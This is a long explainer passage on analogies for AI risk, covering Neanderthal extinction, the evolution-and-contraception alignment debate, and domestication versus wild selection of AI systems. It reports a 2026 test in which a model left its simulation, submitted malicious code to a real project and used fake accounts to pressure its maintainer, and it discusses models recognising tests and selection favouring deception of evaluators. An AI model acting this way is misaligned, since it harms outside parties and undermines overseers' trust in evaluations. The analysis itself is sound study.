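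The answer depends even more on what counts as Neanderthal DNA. The 2% includes only DNA that people inherited from Neanderthal ancestors. But the two species' genomes were already more than 99% identical because they shared earlier ancestors. If any matching sequence counted, nearly the whole Neanderthal genome would have survived even without interbreeding.

It seems reasonable to call this partial genetic survival, but the species did not survive. No living population has the Neanderthals' combination of traits, and no Neanderthal community decides how to use its land. Someone who fears human extinction would probably not be much reassured to learn that 2% of human DNA would be common in whatever came next.

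### Applying the comparison to AI

The comparison with Neanderthals depends on niche overlap, and AI's overlap with humans is only partial. AI systems use electricity, land and water, as people do, but they don't need food. The nearest equivalent of a shared hunting ground may be paid work, because most people rely on wages to buy food. If machines did most jobs more cheaply, people could lose that income. Unlike Neanderthals, however, people have governments that could tax the machines' owners and support everyone else.

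Small population size, the cause that researchers rated highest, doesn't apply to humans today. The current population of 8 billion is more than 100,000 times the highest estimate for Neanderthals, so it could not be wiped out by a few bad winters, as an isolated band of 20 adults could.

Amadei and colleagues put the Neanderthal population at one or two orders of magnitude below that of *Homo sapiens*. If *Homo sapiens* prevailed mainly because they were more numerous, AI systems could gain a similar advantage, since developers can copy them far faster than people can have children. The number of AI systems running may then be as important as how intelligent each one is.

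The researchers in the 2021 survey rated modern humans' cognitive advantages 2.19 on average, below social advantages at 3.19. So the closest biological comparison provides little support for the premise that intelligence decides which species prevails. It is still a reason for concern, because it suggests that one group of humans could replace another without being much cleverer.

Interbreeding has no literal equivalent in AI. AI systems inherit knowledge and language from people through their training data, but no DNA. Someone who sees the persistence of Neanderthal genes as a form of survival might say the same of human ideas in a civilization run by machines. That would be a claim about the survival of culture, and it could be true even if every human had died.

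The pace could also be very different. The sharp fall in Neanderthal numbers lasted about 3,000 years, or 120 generations. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* reports an estimate that a 1.5% drop in infant survival could have led to extinction within 2,000 years. No Neanderthal could have noticed such a slow decline across a continent. Modern governments count births and deaths and would detect a similar decline within years, but AI might change the world much faster than *Homo sapiens* changed Europe.

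People's fears may influence which explanation they choose. Sahlins and Osborne (2026), in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*, describe how modern fears have shaped theories of Neanderthal extinction. Someone worried about AI may find it most natural to think that a cleverer rival replaced the Neanderthals, just as someone worried about global warming may prefer the climate explanation. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt found no correlation between researchers' explanations and their attitudes to social hierarchy or to other species. This is some evidence that politics doesn't drive the scientific disagreement, but they didn't test whether fears about technology do.

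## Is humanity a success or a failure by evolution's own standard?

Whether the Neanderthals succeeded depends on what one counts, because they disappeared but billions of copies of some of their genes survive. The same is true of living humans. Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread, yet people now use contraception. Some writers take this as a warning that training an AI for one goal may produce an AI that pursues another. Others point to the 8 billion humans alive today and say that natural selection did produce people who spread their genes.

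This comparison is about alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intend, and it treats evolution as the maker. The earlier comparisons were about what a capable newcomer does to its neighbours.

### The argument from contraception

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online debate from 2023, quotes a 2022 version of the argument that they are, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares argues that apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and that they can't reason about genes. Humans can, but when they learned what their appetites had evolved for, they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar in AI. When a system's abilities leap forward, he wrote, "its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow, and to fail to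 generalize". He calls such a leap a "sharp left turn".

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make the same argument through a story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *IABIED Book Review*, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that evolution selects for genetic fitness, so humans will care only about that. They will eat whatever is most nourishing and have sex only to produce children. The other predicts a jumble of desires that merely correlated with fitness in the past, such as a taste for sweet food and love of family. The second alien is right, as shown by people eating sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

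The review explains the story in terms of two objectives. The outer objective is the score that a training process uses to choose between possible systems. The inner objective is whatever the resulting system pursues. Several inner objectives can earn the same score during training, so the score can't distinguish between them. In 2022 researchers showed this with a video game called CoinRun. They rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed it.

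*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay hostile to the argument, reduces it to roughly these steps:

1. Evolution's "goal" is to make animals that spread their genes as much as possible.
2. Humans don't want to spread their genes as much as possible.
3. Developers have a goal for their AI systems, and they develop them in a similar way.
4. Therefore the systems won't share that goal.

The last step can be weak or strong. In the weak form, a system *might* not share the goal, and one clear example is enough to show that. The essay accepts this form. Soares and Yudkowsky defend the strong form in their book, arguing that a mature AI's preferences would almost certainly fail to match ours, whatever training it had received. One example can't establish how often something happens, so their claim has to rest mainly on their other arguments, such as the argument that human values are a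 small target among all possible goals.

### Cannell counts the copies

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) reverses the argument by counting humanity as an evolutionary success. Cannell measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. What people have in mind when they eat or have sex doesn't affect the score. By evolution's standard, the human brain produced one of the highest scores ever, whereas human extinction, the outcome people fear from AI, would score zero by human standards.

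Humans do far outnumber the other great apes. There are about 22,000 people for every western lowland gorilla, and about ten million for every Tapanuli orangutan, the rarest great ape. But before farming there were probably only a few million humans, so by the same measure our species was only moderately successful for most of its history. The ratio of humans to other apes also rises when people clear forests, because the other apes become fewer.

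The human population could fall again. If fertility settled at 1.5 children per woman, below the roughly 2.1 needed to replace the population, each generation would be 29% smaller than the last. After about 30 generations, there would be fewer people than there are western lowland gorillas today. One of Cannell's readers thought this unlikely because groups that have many children, such as the Amish, would come to make up most of the population. Another replied that such groups are also open to outside influence, and that none has avoided falling birth rates as countries grow richer.

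Cannell also argues that if intelligence commonly made species lose interest in reproducing, we should find traces of those that did, such as the ruins of elephant cities, and we don't. But the lack of ruins shows only that no other species on Earth built cities. Mayr counted only one species with human-level intelligence, so there has been one trial, and we can discuss it only because that species has not yet died out.

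Cannell's main opponent, who writes as TekhneMakre, says Cannell is measuring the wrong thing. Selection promotes genes that increase their relative frequency (their share of the gene pool), and most people do far less for their own genes than they could. Many couples who could afford to raise children use contraception instead. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and almost none try to father 100 children that way, although that would be about 43 times the world average of 2.3 children per woman.

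Cannell answers that most individuals in many species leave no offspring, and that evolution works by trying many variants and losing most of them. He also thinks a brain that runs on 20 watts couldn't calculate how to maximize fitness, so a good design has to include rough substitutes such as hunger and affection. That is a fair defence of rough substitutes in general, but it doesn't explain why people who know how to have more children, and could easily do so, choose not to.

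The two sides mostly agree about the facts. They reach different verdicts because they use different measures.

| Measure | Verdict on humanity |
|---|---|
| Copies of human genes | More than 10,000 times a typical great ape |
| Relative frequency | Can't rank species; most individuals do less than they could |
| Biomass | At or near the top among animal species |
| Survival | Too early to say; at 300,000 years, humans are younger than the average mammal species gets to be |
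| What people consciously want | Most want some children, but very few want as many copies of their genes as possible |

Cannell dismisses disputes about the exact measure as nitpicking because he thinks humans are a success by any reasonable one. The table partly supports him, since humanity isn't a clear failure on any measure that applies to a whole species. But Soares's argument was about the last row. It concerned what the product of selection wants, which can differ from what it was selected for even if it has scored high so far.

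### A gene that wins while its species dies out

In the comments on Cannell's essay, TekhneMakre described a gene, A, that succeeds if measured by relative frequency but fails if measured by number of copies. The gene helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Perhaps the carriers take more than their share of a food supply and damage it.

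With numbers added, the case works as follows. Let p be the frequency of A. Each generation, the number of non-carriers is multiplied by

1.02 − 0.10p

Carriers leave 5% more offspring, so their number is multiplied by 1.05 times as much. The harm affects carriers and non-carriers equally, so it cancels out when we compare them. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers simply grows by 5% a generation, however much damage A does. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, which is 9,801-fold. The time this takes is

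ln(9,801) ÷ ln(1.05) ≈ 188 generations

Meanwhile, the size of the whole population changes each generation by a factor of

(1.02 − 0.10p) × (1 + 0.05p)

When A is rare, the population grows by about 2% a generation. When everyone has A, the population is multiplied by 0.92 × 1.05, or 0.966, each generation, so it shrinks by 3.4%. The table tracks 10,000 animals and counts one copy of A per carrier.

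| Generation | Frequency of A | Population | Copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 85 | 39% | 33,000 | 13,000 |
| 109 | 67% | 28,000 | 19,000 |
| 190 | 99% | 2,750 | 2,725 |

The population peaks after about 85 generations. The number of copies of A peaks after about 109, and from then on it falls while A's frequency keeps rising. The population would fall below one animal roughly 230 generations later, and until then A would count as a success if measured by frequency.

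TekhneMakre's gene B, by contrast, makes its carriers reproduce slightly less and everyone reproduce slightly more. A species full of B would flourish, but selection within the species removes the gene.

Another commenter argued that frequency is a bad measure because a gene that cut a population from a million to 10 and ended up in all 10 survivors would get a perfect score, although most people would call that an evolutionary failure. A defender of the frequency measure replied that evolution is only the result of some genes outcompeting others and has no goal of avoiding failures such as extinction.

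Cannell answered that a gene like A creates selection pressure at a higher level, because populations that keep it in check outlast those that don't. Organisms do have many defences against stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the body's expense. TekhneMakre accepted that selection between groups happens but considered it far weaker than selection within them. The example shows why it would often be weaker. A takes over in 190 generations, so competition between groups would have to work faster than that or keep carriers from spreading to new groups.

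So selection doesn't reliably maximise copies, and Cannell's score isn't evolution's own standard in any strict sense. Late in their debate, TekhneMakre went further and concluded that evolution has no utility function (a ranking of outcomes that an agent tries to satisfy), so it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with it. He kept a less precise version of the argument, that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced a mind that tries to do something else.

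This version doesn't depend on which measure is right, so Cannell's high score doesn't refute it. His case for optimism is also narrower than the title of his essay suggests. He compares the evolution of brains with the whole AI industry, which tries out many designs and keeps the best. Humanity did well in aggregate although many individuals ignored fitness, so he expects a large population of AI systems to serve humans reasonably well even if many of them don't. He says the comparison would no longer apply if one system took over the world, which would be like a single medieval person gaining magical powers. Cannell put the chance that such a world would still score well on genetic fitness at 50% to 90%, and readily agreed that this leaves a high risk of disaster.

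### Selection for existence

Katja Grace, co-author of the step-by-step version of the second species argument, also thinks humans are surprisingly well aligned with natural selection, but she uses a broader measure. If humans were aligned with spreading as many of their genes as possible, she says, this rich age would be full of families with fifty children. But in its broadest sense, selection favours whatever tends to exist, including rocks, tools and ideas as well as genes. Humans have a decent chance of spreading to other stars and lasting a very long time. Grace finds this striking because human urges suited life 200,000 years ago, and one might have expected them to fail in the modern world. She also thinks there is a large chance that humanity will destroy itself first.

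One reader objected that natural selection, as biologists use the term, does not reward total existence, and will favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction. Gene A is an example. Grace had said her definition might not be the dictionary one, so the objection doesn't refute her, but it means her conclusion is about a different process from the one in Soares's argument.

A stronger reply is that staying alive and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so we would expect capable agents to do both whatever they ultimately want. Human survival is therefore poor evidence that selection gave humans the goal of surviving. Applied to AI, Grace's argument suggests that AI systems will become very good at continuing to exist, but an AI that had escaped its makers' control could be good at that too.

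Her broad measure raises a further problem. Suppose people someday replace their DNA with another material that does the same job better. One reader pointed out that evolution has only selected genes made of DNA, so its history doesn't settle whether this would count as a triumph or a total failure. Training data leave the same kind of gap, because a record of which answers earned a reward doesn't determine what should count as a good answer in a situation that never came up.

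### Did people stop wanting what selection favoured?

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI alignment, disputes both premises about humans. He first denies that evolution optimises for fitness. He imagines someone breeding moths for a light colour, starting with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If colour depends on one gene with a light and a dark variant, the light variant goes from 60% of the gene pool to

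(36 × 2 + 36) ÷ (80 × 2) = 67.5%

When a breeder selects for pale moths, the light variant has higher fitness, but the breeder's target is paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly the breeder selects for it. Sotala sees natural selection the same way, except that its target keeps changing. In England, dark moths did better when soot blackened the cities, and light ones did better again when the air cleared. He argues that AI training is different because developers can keep the target fixed, so an AI should be more likely to do what they selected it for.

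Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied that the changes of colour weren't random. Light or dark moths became common because they survived and reproduced better, so survival and reproduction are closer to the real target than any colour is. He compared this with AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which might learn a tactic early in training and drop it once its opponents can defend against it, though the target is still to win. Sotala answered that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can reverse completely. For example, some bacteria benefit from making a poison and its antidote while their rivals have no defence, but once all the survivors are immune, they benefit from making neither.

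Gao seems right about the moths. A breeder chooses a colour and then decides which moths reproduce, while in the wild the surroundings determine which moths reproduce and the colour follows. But Sotala points out in reply that evolution never selected any animal for having the idea of fitness, which matters for the analogy. It selected for particular traits in particular places, so it isn't surprising that no such idea came to govern behaviour.

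Sotala's second objection is to the usual story about contraception, which assumes that people had children because they wanted sex, until technology separated the two. He argues that the desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby dies unless someone wants to keep it alive. Many foraging peoples limited their families by killing or abandoning newborns. Among the Ache of Paraguay, this happened to about a fifth of children. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, it happened after 54 of 141 births. Farmers, for whom children were useful workers, had larger families. Sotala concludes that evolution gave people several desires, including one for children, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. Modern people still have the same desires. In a 2022 poll he cites, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

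Gao agreed that the desires are the same, and said the argument had always assumed so. The danger is that the same desires now have different consequences. An AI might please people during training because doing so helps it get something else it wants, and stop when it no longer needs to. On this view, the AI's goal doesn't change when it turns against its makers.

After this exchange, Sotala accepted the weak form of the argument, that a goal can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. He still rejected a strong form, that human history shows the behaviour will become almost unrecognisable. The 78% figure supports him. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could, but a maker who wanted beings that care about their offspring would be fairly satisfied with humans, while one who wanted as many copies of certain genes as possible would be very disappointed.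 Whether an AI developer resembles the first maker or the second depends on whether people will be content with systems that care about them among other things.

### Is evolution a fair comparison for training?

All of this assumes that evolution belongs in the same reference class as AI training. Quintin Pope disputes that in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that evolution works on two levels: it selects genomes, and each genome builds a brain that learns from its own experience and then dies. A brain that makes two small adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, and evolution takes one step in that time. Until humans had culture, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Pope estimates that even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.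 He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly, and that AI has no comparable body of lost learning that anyone could start preserving.

He makes a related point about contraception. Soares treats humans as one system that evolution trained in the ancestral world and then released into the modern one. But each person starts learning from scratch at birth, so ancient and modern people are more like separate training runs on different data, and it would be odd to expect them to behave alike.

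Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. When their cars explode, other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars, because they would never make that mistake. Likewise, no developer would build a learning system without reference to human aims, give it a billion times as much computation as the process supervising it, and let it run unchecked.

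The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this standard would rule out most arguments from a reference class, since past cases always differ from the new one in how they came about. He also argued that if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so the opposite must be at least somewhat worrying.

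Pope replied in terms of probabilities. Two hypotheses might explain why humans don't pursue fitness. Either training processes generally fail to instil their targets, or something particular to evolution is responsible. The odds between them change according to

new odds = old odds × P(humans diverge | general tendency) ÷ P(humans diverge | particular to evolution)

If humans would almost certainly have diverged either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their divergence is almost no evidence of a general tendency. Mowshowitz's imaginary world would be informative, but Pope considers it nearly impossible. If divergence was 99% likely from causes particular to evolution, and certain under a general tendency, then observing it raises the odds of a general tendency by only about 1%. If it was 50% likely from those particular causes, the odds double. The weight the human case deserves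 therefore depends on how well we understand why humans diverged.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks we don't understand well enough how human abilities grew. Animals pass on a good deal without genes. They teach and imitate, and beavers leave dams for their young. Kulveit asks why a wider channel between generations didn't evolve earlier if it was so valuable. Perhaps the decisive event was the start of culture, which became a second, faster kind of evolution. One reader answered that beaver dams and imitation carry much less information than speech and can't explain *why* something works. Kulveit's doubts still seem reasonable, since researchers disagree about what set humans apart.

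His objection has less force against Pope's account of contraception. A genome can build a body that feels hunger, but it is hard to see how it could write a concept such as genetic fitness into a brain that has to learn all its concepts from scratch. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the same point. Evolution produces only a genome, whereas AI training directly adjusts the system that will do the thinking. Evolution's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether AI developers can succeed. Developers can also examine a system's behaviour and retrain it, which evolution couldn't do with any individual brain.

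Kulveit notes that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours, but most other animals have never had much opportunity to become misaligned. When they do, they can fail in ways similar to humans. Males of one Australian jewel beetle species try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shinier than any female. Beetles have no science or culture, so a new environment is enough to separate a desire from its purpose. This is better evidence for the weak form of the argument than contraception is, because the beetle's behavior can't be explained as a considered decision to have fewer offspring.

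In a 2025 review of the debate, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes also found the usual comparison with evolution poor, but he did not conclude that the worry behind it was mistaken. He gave more weight to whether AI will learn autonomously, coming up with new ideas and judging for itself which make sense, as people do. In an earlier comment on Pope's essay, he had said that language models of the time couldn't do this, although AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, could. A system that keeps discovering new options will keep facing choices that its makers never trained it on. This reason for concern can be stated and tested without comparing AI to human evolution.

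### What trained models do

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that evidence about AI systems has made the analogy with evolution obsolete. The essay notes that the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties is a sensible starting point for predicting the next war. But it would be absurd to use that fact to estimate the casualties in a war already under way, because even poor information about that war would be more useful. The essay allows that an analogy with evolution might have been part of a reasonable guess about AI in 2005, but people can now look at how trained models behave in situations unlike their training.

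Some of this evidence is reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases.

A few months later, in another test, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them internet access, disabled some of their safeguards, and asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went outside the simulation, submitted malicious code to a real software project, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting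 real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

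This bears directly on one part of Soares's argument. A person or a model can know what someone intends without acting on it. People who know what sex evolved for still use contraception, and a model that can state the limits of its task may still ignore them. The replays are much better evidence of this than contraception is, because researchers could run the scenario again and question the model about it.

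In another respect, Mythos 5 did the opposite of what the analogy suggests. Humans neglect genetic fitness and enjoy the things that used to raise it, whereas the model seems to have pursued success at its assigned task too hard, to the detriment of other people. Whether that counts as missing its training target depends on how one describes the target. If the target was "solve the task", the model was pursuing it faithfully, but if it was "solve the task within the limits you were given", the model had learned only half of it. Cannell and his critics were divided by the same ambiguity, but here the model's makers can say which target they meant.

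So the essay is right about present-day models. Nobody could have used evolution to predict 9 runs in 43, or the invalid reasons the model gave for treating its targets as simulated. But choosing which tests to rely on raises the reference class problem again. The 9 runs in 43 (21%) come from a test of hacking ability with internet access and without the usual safeguards. That figure doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use, or the chance that a future system will do something similar in a job that nobody has tested.

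The essay's comparison with war also works less well for that future system, because we can observe a war that is under way, but AI much more capable than humans doesn't exist yet. Tests of today's models are evidence about their successors only if the successors resemble them. That is another transfer assumption, though a far safer one than assuming that AI resembles apes, since developers build each generation with many of the same methods as the last.

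Even that step is uncertain because the models may recognise that they are being tested. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. When nothing suggests a test, the newer models should behave just as well if training is responsible, but the attacks should return if awareness is. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning says that the situation is simulated, since Mythos 5 reasoned that way about real people too.

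## Wild selection or domestication as the model for AI development

Training shapes each AI model, but companies also choose between models, releasing some, abandoning others, and basing the next version on the ones that did well. Over many versions this amounts to selection, and people disagree about which biological cases it most resembles. We might expect AI systems that look after themselves at our expense if it is like natural selection in the wild, but tamer systems, closer to dogs, if it is like breeding.

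### The case for selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known argument for the wild comparison in 2023. He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs in any population that meets all of them:

- Variation: members of the population differ from one another.
- Retention: later members tend to resemble earlier ones.
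- Differential success, or fitness: some variants spread more than others.

None of the conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three. Companies build different systems, and users adapt them to different jobs. Developers reuse code, data and designs from one version to the next. Customers and competitors copy the systems that work well and drop the rest.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense. He expects competition to favour similar behaviour in AI. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. A system that seems more useful than it is will win customers, and one that is hard to switch off will keep running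 after people have switched off the others. Companies that check every decision will lose to rivals that let AI decide.

Animals do help one another, but Hendrycks thinks the usual reasons won't protect people. One reason is kinship. Selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Humans and AI systems aren't kin, so r is zero and the condition fails however small the cost. Another reason is that animals return favours, but this works only while humans have something to offer. Hendrycks puts more hope in carefully designed goals, regulation, and groups of AI systems that band together against any that try to seize power.

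### Breeding meets the same conditions

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since puppies vary, resemble their parents, and differ in how many descendants they leave. But people often killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. So we can infer from Lewontin's conditions that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour.

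Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Darwin would have agreed up to a point. According to Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, he treated breeding as a real case of evolution, not just a helpful analogy. Boudry and Friederich don't dispute this, but they argue that the difference matters a great deal for predicting behavior, which was Hendrycks's aim. That seems right, since wolves and poodles are both products of selection and that alone doesn't show which is safer to live with.

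They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AI models are domesticated so far, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. But domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Breeders produced the American Bully XL, a dog that can be dangerous even to its owner, and an army could likewise select AI systems for how well they kill.

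Biologists still disagree about how to define domestication. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely accept a critic's complaint that one recent definition removes the distinction between domesticated species and those that merely live alongside people, such as rats. The distinction is worth keeping for AI because people can control the number of poodles but have never managed to control the number of rats.

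### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in a 2009 book that populations can be more or less Darwinian and can be placed in a "space" with several dimensions. A review by O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five: how faithfully offspring inherit traits (H), how much members of the population vary (V), how far they compete to reproduce (α), how smoothly fitness changes as traits change (C), and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck or location (S).

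*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains how a low score on each of these weakens selection. If H is very low, copying errors destroy useful traits faster than they can build up. If S is very low, survival is mostly chance. If C is very low, small improvements don't lead to further ones, and the population stops improving.

The table gives rough scores for five kinds of population. Two added rows cover who does the selecting and who controls reproduction, the factors Boudry and Friederich consider most important.

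| Dimension | Wild wolves | Pedigree dogs | Crops | Bacteria under antibiotics | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful inheritance (H) | High | High | High, especially in cloned crops | High | Near-perfect for copies, mixed between versions |
| Variation (V) | High | Low within a breed | Low in many modern varieties | High, as there are so many cells | Few models, large differences |
| Competition (α) | High | High, for places in breeding programmes | High, for farmers' fields | High | High, for computing power and customers |
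| Smoothness (C) | Fairly high | Fairly high | Fairly high | Mixed, as one mutation can bring resistance | Mixed, as engineers make large jumps |
| Own traits matter (S) | High | High | High | High | Intermediate, as price and marketing also matter |
| What selects | Surroundings | Breeders | Farmers and plant breeders | The drug | Developers, customers and regulators |
| Who controls reproduction | Nobody | People | People | Nobody | People, so far |

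On Godfrey-Smith's five dimensions, pedigree dogs and bacteria under antibiotics differ mainly in variation. Yet dogs make good pets, while drug-resistant infections kill more than a million people a year. The last two rows of the table explain most of this difference in outcomes. The bacteria are an especially useful case because people create the selection pressure by taking the drug. People still get the opposite of what they want because they don't control which bacteria reproduce.

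O'Connor doubts that a single score can capture a dimension like smoothness. Small changes might always have moderate effects in one population, while in another half of them might do nothing and the other half have large, erratic effects. The two populations could have the same average but evolve very differently. Godfrey-Smith responds by scoring populations only as high, intermediate or low, and by treating the space as an aid to thinking.

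AI development is very different from the wild selection that produced wolves. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, and companies borrow one another's ideas, so lineages mix instead of branching separately. But a process isn't safer just because it is less Darwinian, because a deliberate change can give the next version a dangerous trait that wild selection would have taken thousands of generations to produce.

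### The tame foxes

The best-known attempt to breed for tameness began in Siberia in 1959. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His staff tested the pups every month by offering them food while trying to stroke them. They didn't train the foxes and kept contact with people short, so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect genes. They bred only the tamest foxes, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females.

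By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do, and the researchers put them in a new "elite" class. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported in 1999 that this class had grown from 18% of pups in the tenth generation to 35% in the twentieth and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations. The team used the same method to breed a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile.

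Some of the tame foxes also had white patches, curly tails or floppy ears. Many biologists took this as evidence that selecting for tameness also produces a set of physical changes, known as domestication syndrome. Trut's figures support this more strongly for some traits than for others. A white patch on the head appeared in about 12% of the tame foxes and 0.7% of other farmed foxes, but floppy ears were rare in both, at 0.23% and 0.17%.

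In 2020 Kathryn Lord and her colleagues traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Old photographs show that some of the island's foxes were already tame and spotted. So Belyaev hadn't started with wild animals, and some of the supposed side effects were older than his experiment. Trut and two colleagues replied that the island's foxes were not comparable to Belyaev's. The criticism weakens the claims about domestication syndrome and about how fast a wild animal can become tame. It weakens the main result much less, because the two lines came from similar farm stock and still diverged, one becoming tamer and the other more aggressive.

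For AI, the more important limitation is that the fox experiment selected for almost nothing but tameness, whereas AI developers want both ability and good behaviour. If a breeder wants the top 20% on each of two unrelated traits, only 4% of candidates qualify. A fox farm has enough animals to select that strictly, but a company that trains a few large models a year has too few candidates. Unlike Belyaev, though, developers can also retrain a badly behaved model.

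### Getting more than you selected for

Breeders often get traits they never wanted. Those who select dogs for flat faces get dogs that struggle to breathe. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps. They withdrew it about three years later because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the domestication side, arguing that AI systems selected for usefulness will be submissive and have no drive to dominate anyone. The danger it identifies is flattery, a possible side effect of this selection, because a system that always agrees can reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs.

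Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They worry about both. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their reason. Farmers kept control of their animals because they selected for traits, such as milk yield, that had nothing to do with control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape.

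Boudry restated the domestication argument in a 2026 reply to their paper, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Boudry points out that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, which shows that greater ability does not always reduce control. But chess programs are good only at chess, whereas an AI system that developers select for finding flaws in software gets better at something it might need in order to escape. The NESS (2026) notes that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, so the history of domestication does not include the most important case.

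Deception is the side effect that worries people most. Boudry and Friederich argue that explaining selfish AI by its deceptive intentions is close to circular, because a system needs some selfishness before it has a reason to hide it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows how selection could favour deception without any such intention. In his model, AI systems design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each one gets. People therefore control reproduction completely. But suppose a system's success depends on two things:

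fitness = genuine ability + ability to fool evaluators

A system with 70 points of ability and 20 of deception then beats an honest one with 85 points of ability. Harris proves that selection will favour both ability and deception in the long run, provided that fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some chance of founding a line of successors just like itself. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement.

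Boudry replies to such worries that deception harms a model's prospects, because companies retrain models when they find it. This is true when they find the deception, but Harris's result concerns deception they miss. Retraining only on detected cases could make undetected deception a larger share of the total.

The quality of the tests is therefore crucial. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that evaluators of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a badly behaved dog can bite only a few people, while an AI model may be used a million times a day. If the model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence,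 which would mean 3,000 failures a day.

### Competition among the breeders

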